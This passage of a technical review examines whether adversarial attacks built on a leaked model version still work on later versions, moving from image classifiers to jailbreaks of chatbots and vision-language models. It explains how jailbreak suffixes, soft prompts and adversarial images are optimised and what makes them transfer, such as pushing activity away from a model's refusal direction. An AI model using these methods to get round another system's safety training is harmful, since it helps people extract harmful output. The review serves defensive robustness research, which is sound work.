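Careful training alone protects against one leak by Shan and colleagues' 20% standard, and adding the filter raises that to about four. An attacker who submitted only attacks that fooled every leaked version did slightly better, with a success rate against the eighth version of 84% without the filter and 28% with it.

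Gradient alignment helps explain why one-to-one transfer is such a poor guide. Suppose all the versions have gradients of equal length, and every pair has an alignment of 0.2. The average of seven gradients then has an alignment of

$$\frac{7 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{7 + 42 \times 0.2}} \approx 0.36$$

with the eighth. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each version and keeps what they share. The attacker gains a lot from extra leaks even though no single leaked version is a good surrogate.

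The two-dimensional model is also most misleading here. In the SVM sequence, no point can fool both of the first two versions, but on the real tasks, more than 90% of the ensemble attacks fooled every leaked version. An image has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a perturbation that fools many models at once.

Choosing the hidden data carefully still worked better than the alternatives. With Neo's random hidden images, 99.9% of ensemble attacks fooled the eighth version without the filter, and 56.1% did with it. Eight models trained with TRS also did worse than the chosen sequence, as did versions that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. This last result fits the SVM analysis, but it may not hold for every kind of model or attack, since changing the seed reduced the Gmail classifier's vulnerability to single-model attacks much more.

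TRS was also far slower. Training its eight models took more than 100 minutes for each pass through CIFAR10, while training all 50 candidates took 29 minutes. Even so, Ding and colleagues found that training 50 candidates on ImageNet took too much computation.

### Attacks that the selection didn't use

The owner picks the candidate that best resists PGD, so the chosen model might have weaknesses that PGD doesn't reveal. Ding and colleagues repeated the CIFAR10 test with CW and EAD, and their sequence again resisted attacks better than the alternatives. PGD still transferred best. If selection had only improved resistance to PGD, we would expect CW or EAD to transfer better.

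This is only modestly reassuring, because all three attacks follow the gradients of the leaked versions. The tests didn't include methods designed to improve transfer, such as searches for flat regions, and Ding and colleagues say that later work should try stronger attacks. The selection also used attacks on test images, which could make the chosen versions look slightly better than they are.

The main figures also describe protection for only one target label. That might be enough for an insurer worried mainly about false melanoma diagnoses, but many services have to protect every label. When Ding and colleagues protected three CIFAR10 labels, ensemble attacks on the eighth version succeeded 85.8% of the time without the filter and 27.0% with it.

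### Keeping the leaked network and adding a module

Shin and colleagues, two of whom work at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), avoid training a new network. As described earlier, they freeze the leaked one and insert a small module after its first activation layer. The module gradually changes the features $h$ that reach it, according to the equation

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -W^\top\sigma(Wh) - \alpha h + F(h_0)$$

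where $h_0$ is the features' starting value, $W$ holds learned filters, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, $F$ is a small learned function and $\alpha$ is a damping constant of 0.12. For a given $h_0$, this is equivalent to rolling downhill in a bowl with one lowest point. Training adjusts the bowl so that an attacked image ends up close to where the unaltered image would. Shin and colleagues also limit the size of $W$, because otherwise the gradients grow so large that training fails.

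For the CIFAR10 model mentioned earlier, the module outperformed adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network on attacked images. Under standard attacks made on the leaked model, accuracy was 84.8% with the module and 75.6% with fine-tuning, a difference of 9.2 points, although the abstract gives 6.2. Results elsewhere were mixed. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR100, which has 100 labels, the module was more accurate than fine-tuning on ordinary images (72.5%, compared with 60.0%) but less accurate under attacks designed to transfer (46.1%, compared with 55.6%).

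Shin and colleagues suggest that the WideResNet's few, wide layers let the perturbation spread before it reached the module. Another test supports this explanation. Moving the module from the second activation layer of a ResNet18 to the fourth lowered accuracy under transfer attacks from 53.3% to 31.4%.

The module's main advantage is speed. With 5% of the CIFAR10 training data, it brought an InceptionV3 model to 74.2% accuracy under standard attacks, while fine-tuning reached 68.8% after a full pass through the data. Shin and colleagues report a best result of 81.6% for fine-tuning, although they also write that the module's early result surpasses it.

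Shin and colleagues simulated an attacker who kept up to 30 leaked versions and combined their weights or gradients. Accuracy stayed stable through all 30 leaks when the owner had trained the module on attacks that averaged the leaked versions' gradients, but it fell sharply after 10 to 12 leaks when the training attacks averaged the weights instead. The researchers contrast the 30 leaks with a limit of eight to ten for Neo, but they didn't run Neo under the same conditions.

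These tests assume that the attacker has the frozen network and every old module, but attacks only those. An attacker who knew the method could train new modules instead. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has 10% as much data as the owner, twice what a module needs. At the reported training speed, an InceptionV3 module would take less than a minute to train on one graphics processor. The attacker could train dozens and fit one perturbation to all of them, much as attackers in the Gmail study recovered most of their success by training more models. Shin and colleagues don't test this attack. It might be especially effective against a frozen network, because the attacker would already know everything about the successor except its module.

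## Whether the gap appears in language and image-generating models

The evidence for the gap comes mostly from classifiers, which pick one of a fixed set of labels. Generative models produce text or pictures, and attacks on them have other aims. The most studied attack is the *jailbreak*, an input that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker with the model's weights usually chooses the opening of a compliant reply and searches for an input that makes it more probable. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of that opening, summed over its *tokens*, the words and word fragments the model reads and writes.

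The relevant test after a leak is how well an old attack works on a later version of the same model. Many studies instead try attacks on another company's models. Those models differ in much more than their training run, so an attack's failure on them doesn't show how retraining alone would affect it.

### Searching over words

An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount but can change a text only by swapping one token for another. The best text for an attack is therefore not the minimum of a smooth loss function, so the earlier calculations about shifts, tilts and curvature don't apply to it.

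The optimality gap still exists, because some permitted text has the lowest loss on the successor. Suppose an attacker has three candidate texts, with losses of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90 on the leaked model and 0.30, 0.12 and 0.95 on the successor. The attacker picks the first, but the second has the lowest loss on the successor, so the gap is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. If retraining changes the loss of every text by at most $e$, the gap can't exceed $2e$, because the chosen text's loss rises by at most $e$ and any other text's loss falls by at most $e$.

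The argument that attacks lose some effectiveness on average also carries over, since it compares the best attacks and doesn't depend on slopes. But it holds only if the owner trained both versions in the same way. Chatbot developers often train a new version to refuse known jailbreaks, and an old attack can then fail without having overfitted to the old version. The optimality gap may even be small, as in the earlier example of a successor that was harder to fool.

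The loss also predicts success less reliably than it does for a classifier, because success depends on whether the whole reply is harmful. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that some successful attacks produced harmful replies quite unlike the target replies used in the search.

### Successive releases of a chatbot

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested the same adversarial texts on successive releases of several language models. The researchers have since extended the work to GPT-4o and Qwen 3, which are also now several generations old. In one set of tests, they slightly altered the instructions or questions in a task where the model had to classify a sentence, for example by deciding whether a film review was positive. The table shows the results for three releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on film reviews.

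| Release | Accuracy, ordinary instructions | Accuracy, altered instructions | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

The altered instructions remained effective on the later releases. The November release did very badly with both altered and ordinary instructions, and Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format. GPT-4o showed a milder version of the same pattern. On a language-inference task with altered instructions, its three releases were 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0% accurate.

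These results don't measure the gap, however. The altered texts came from smaller models such as T5, not from an earlier GPT release, so they had no special fit to the old version to lose on the new one. The jailbreak tests used automated methods that revise each attempt in response to the target model's replies, so they show how easy each release was to attack directly.

A smaller experiment shows how much safety training can change such results. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate rose from 14% to 44% for one jailbreak method, from 17% to 86% for another and from 16% to 91% for a third. It also refused 81% of plain harmful questions, up from 31%, which means much of the improvement came from a general increase in refusals. The model's score on the film-review test fell from 0.84 to 0.52.

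### Base models and their descendants

The owner of a small classifier can retrain it from scratch after a leak. This is usually too expensive for a large language model, so developers *fine-tune* the existing weights, which means training them further on new examples. A successor made this way starts with the same weights as its predecessor.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made jailbreaks on several published models and tested them on five fine-tuned descendants of each. The attacks transferred significantly better to the attacked model's own descendants than to those of other models. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to predict, from the original model's internal activity alone, which jailbreaks would carry over. Its success suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the weakness in place. But some jailbreaks that worked on the original must have failed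 on its descendants, or there would have been nothing to predict, so the attacks evidently depend partly on features of the original that fine-tuning changes.

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test with *soft prompts*, lists of numbers that an attacker feeds directly into a language model in place of words. Soft prompts can change by any small amount, so the valleys reappear. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps, up to step 800. Soft prompts made on one of the 13 models consistently worked on the others, and many worked as well there as on the model they were made on.

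Soft prompts almost always failed when transferred between models from different developers, whose internal activity was also much less similar. The average cosine similarity between two models' activity on the same text was below 0.05 for independently developed models and above 0.9 for the 13 related models. However, 800 steps is a short training run, and a company preparing a new release might change the weights much more.

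### Image attacks on later versions

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, provide the clearest evidence for the gap outside classifiers. In a common design, an image encoder processes the picture and passes the result through a small connector network to a language model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 such models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimising images to make a model answer harmful requests. The images worked on every model they were optimised against but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once didn't help either.

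They then tested close relatives of the attacked model, all with the same starting weights. Another language model scored how harmful and useful the replies were.

| What differed in the target | Score without an attack | Score with the transferred image | Score on the attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | About 15% | 40% to 60% | About 87.5% |
| Two more passes through the same data | About 30% | About 40% | About 87.5% |

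With extra training data, the adversarial image kept between about a third and three fifths of its effect. After two more passes through the same data, it kept only about a sixth. The second target is an unusually close successor because it is the attacked model itself after more training. Transfer declined steadily as the amount of extra training increased.

General robustness is unlikely to explain the gap, since Schaeffer and colleagues could jailbreak every model they attacked directly. They also found that an image fitted to eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as possible on the target. As with Gmail's file-type classifier, effective attacks existed, but searching on a single model had not found them.

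One kind of related model resisted even the attack on eight models. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training it with the language model, whereas in most of the other models the two were trained together from the start. The connector therefore seems to matter a great deal. Soft prompts bypass it, which may also help explain why they kept working after fine-tuning so much better than images did, although the amount of extra training also differed between the two experiments.

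### Why the images are so fragile

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) examined the loss around image jailbreaks on one vision-language model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The loss was nearly zero at the attacked image. Changing the pixels by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss fastest brought it above 0.28, which was enough to make the attack fail. That is about a quarter of the pixel change the attack itself was allowed to make. Retraining needn't shift the loss surface in the worst direction for the attacker, so this test may exaggerate how easily a successor would defeat the attack. Lin and colleagues also changed the model's weights slightly, which imitates a successor more directly, and a change of 0.0002 undid the attack.

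More optimisation seems to have made the images depend on less general patterns. Between 150 and 250 rounds, the attack relied mainly on broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. By round 750, removing a single band of fine detail made it fail. The researchers designed a search that limits this dependence and favours flatter regions. On one set of harmful requests, it raised transfer to a newer LLaVA model from 61% to 69%, and to Idefics3 from 53% to 64%.

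Even the ordinary attacks in that comparison transferred far more often than Schaeffer and colleagues' results would suggest, but the two studies measure success differently. For example, Lin and colleagues' attacks took an average of about 45 queries against the newer LLaVA model, and repeated attempts give a weak attack more chances to work.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that adversarial images may overfit to one model's quirks because the attacker has so many images to choose from. There are about $10^{104}$ possible texts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 160,000. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images. But the count can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers also accept an enormous number of images, and attacks often transfer between them.

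Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues later proposed another. They distinguish attacks on the data that all models receive from attacks on a model's internal representation of those data. In their simplest case, a network turns an input into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network always gives the same output but uses a rotated version of the list. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. If the attacker instead adds a change directly to the list, the best change for the first network points along $w$. The share of its effect that survives on the second is

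$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

where $Q$ is the rotation. This is a cosine, like gradient alignment. For a random rotation it is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 numbers in the list, that is about 0.012, so the attack loses nearly 99% of its effect although the two networks are indistinguishable from outside.

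The researchers argue that text is the real data of a vision-language model. They think a picture acts more like a change to the model's internal state, because each model's connector translates pictures differently. To test this, they made text jailbreaks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, while image jailbreaks had barely transferred. Attacks on the connector's output, optimised against the language model alone, also transferred.

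These results support the claim that transfer fails at the connector. Calling a picture an internal change is less convincing as a general rule, because pixels are an input here just as they are for a classifier. Transfer seems to depend on whether two models process the input similarly. Additional training can reduce that similarity, which would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' images worked progressively less well on later checkpoints.

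### Jailbreaks between different language models

Some optimised texts transfer even between language models from different developers. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes, which are short strings of apparent nonsense that an attacker adds to the end of a request. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests.

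Their explanation uses the *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's internal activity that makes it more likely to refuse. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If $v$ is this direction, $a$ the activity for a harmful request and $a'$ the activity after adding a suffix, the *suffix push* is

$$a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

Suffixes that pushed the model's activity further away from refusal were more likely to work on requests other than the one they were made for. With the other measured factors at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Similarity in meaning between the two requests had little effect.

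Ball and colleagues mostly analysed transfer between requests on the same model. The only two models they analysed transfer between were Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For suffixes made on Llama and tried on Qwen, the same increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. Too few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama for the analysis to find any significant effect. Attacks made on the harder model to attack worked better on the easier one than the reverse, which resembles the asymmetry between weakly and strongly regularised classifiers.

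The push also appears to make attempts succeed more often. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to reward it, the share of successful attempts on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This suggests that a suffix made on a leaked model is more likely to work on the successor if it suppresses refusal through a representation that both models share. A developer might therefore block many old suffixes by changing that representation, but the researchers didn't test this.

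Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and sampled ten replies to each prompt. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both represented the same prompts, from a set of 10,000 harmless ones, as close neighbours. They then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor between very similar models, but its quality varied between dissimilar ones.

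These prompts came from a fixed collection, and the researchers didn't tune them to the model whose results they used for prediction. The test is therefore better evidence about weaknesses that models share than about how much effectiveness a tailored attack loses when used on another model. The results also fit the shared-feature explanation for classifiers, if similar representations take the place of similar fragile features.

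In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests. In all three pairs they tested, jailbreaks made on the imitator then worked better on the original. In one of these pairs, imitation raised the models' similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. An attacker could in principle train a leaked model to imitate its successor in the same way. But imitation hardly changed the similarity of models from the same family, which were presumably already similar.

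### Protecting photographs from image generators

In image generation, people may add perturbations as a defense. A few photographs of someone are enough to fine-tune a model such as Stable Diffusion to produce new pictures of that person. Adding a protective perturbation to the photographs is meant to spoil those new pictures. The photographs stay online while developers release new models, so the protection has to work on later versions too.

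Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested this on three versions of Stable Diffusion. They made the perturbations on one version, with a budget of 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, then fine-tuned each version on the protected photographs and scored the pictures it generated. A higher score means worse pictures. The table shows how much the perturbations raised the score compared with unprotected photographs.

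| Perturbation made on | Tried on 1.4 | Tried on 1.5 | Tried on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Version 1.5 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Version 2.1 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 10.4 |

Perturbations made on the two older versions worked slightly better on version 2.1 than those made on 2.1 itself. The only clear loss was in the opposite direction, where perturbations made on 2.1 had about 30% less effect on 1.5 than those made on 1.5.

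A transferred attack can't really beat the best attack on the same model. The search raised the model's training loss, while the table reports picture quality, so the best perturbation by one measure may not be the best by the other. The experiment therefore shows that the protection still worked in practice, but not whether it had an optimality gap in the loss.

The way Xu and colleagues made the perturbations may have helped. They kept training part of the model during the search, so the perturbation couldn't overfit to one fixed set of weights. It also only had to cause general damage, whereas an image jailbreak must produce a particular kind of reply. The protection was also much less fragile than Lin and colleagues' image jailbreaks. Compressing the protected photographs as medium-quality JPEG files barely changed the score.

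Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 to 2.1 use a type of network called a U-Net, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer. Perturbations made on version 1.5 visibly distorted version 3's faces and artworks, but the researchers judged only example pictures and called the result "not yet conclusive".

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reported in 2021 that later face-recognition models overcame perturbations added to photographs to defeat earlier models. Someone who posts a protected photograph can't change copies that others have saved, and anyone with a copy can wait for a better model. The Stable Diffusion test covers only three related versions, so it can't rule out the same outcome for image generators.
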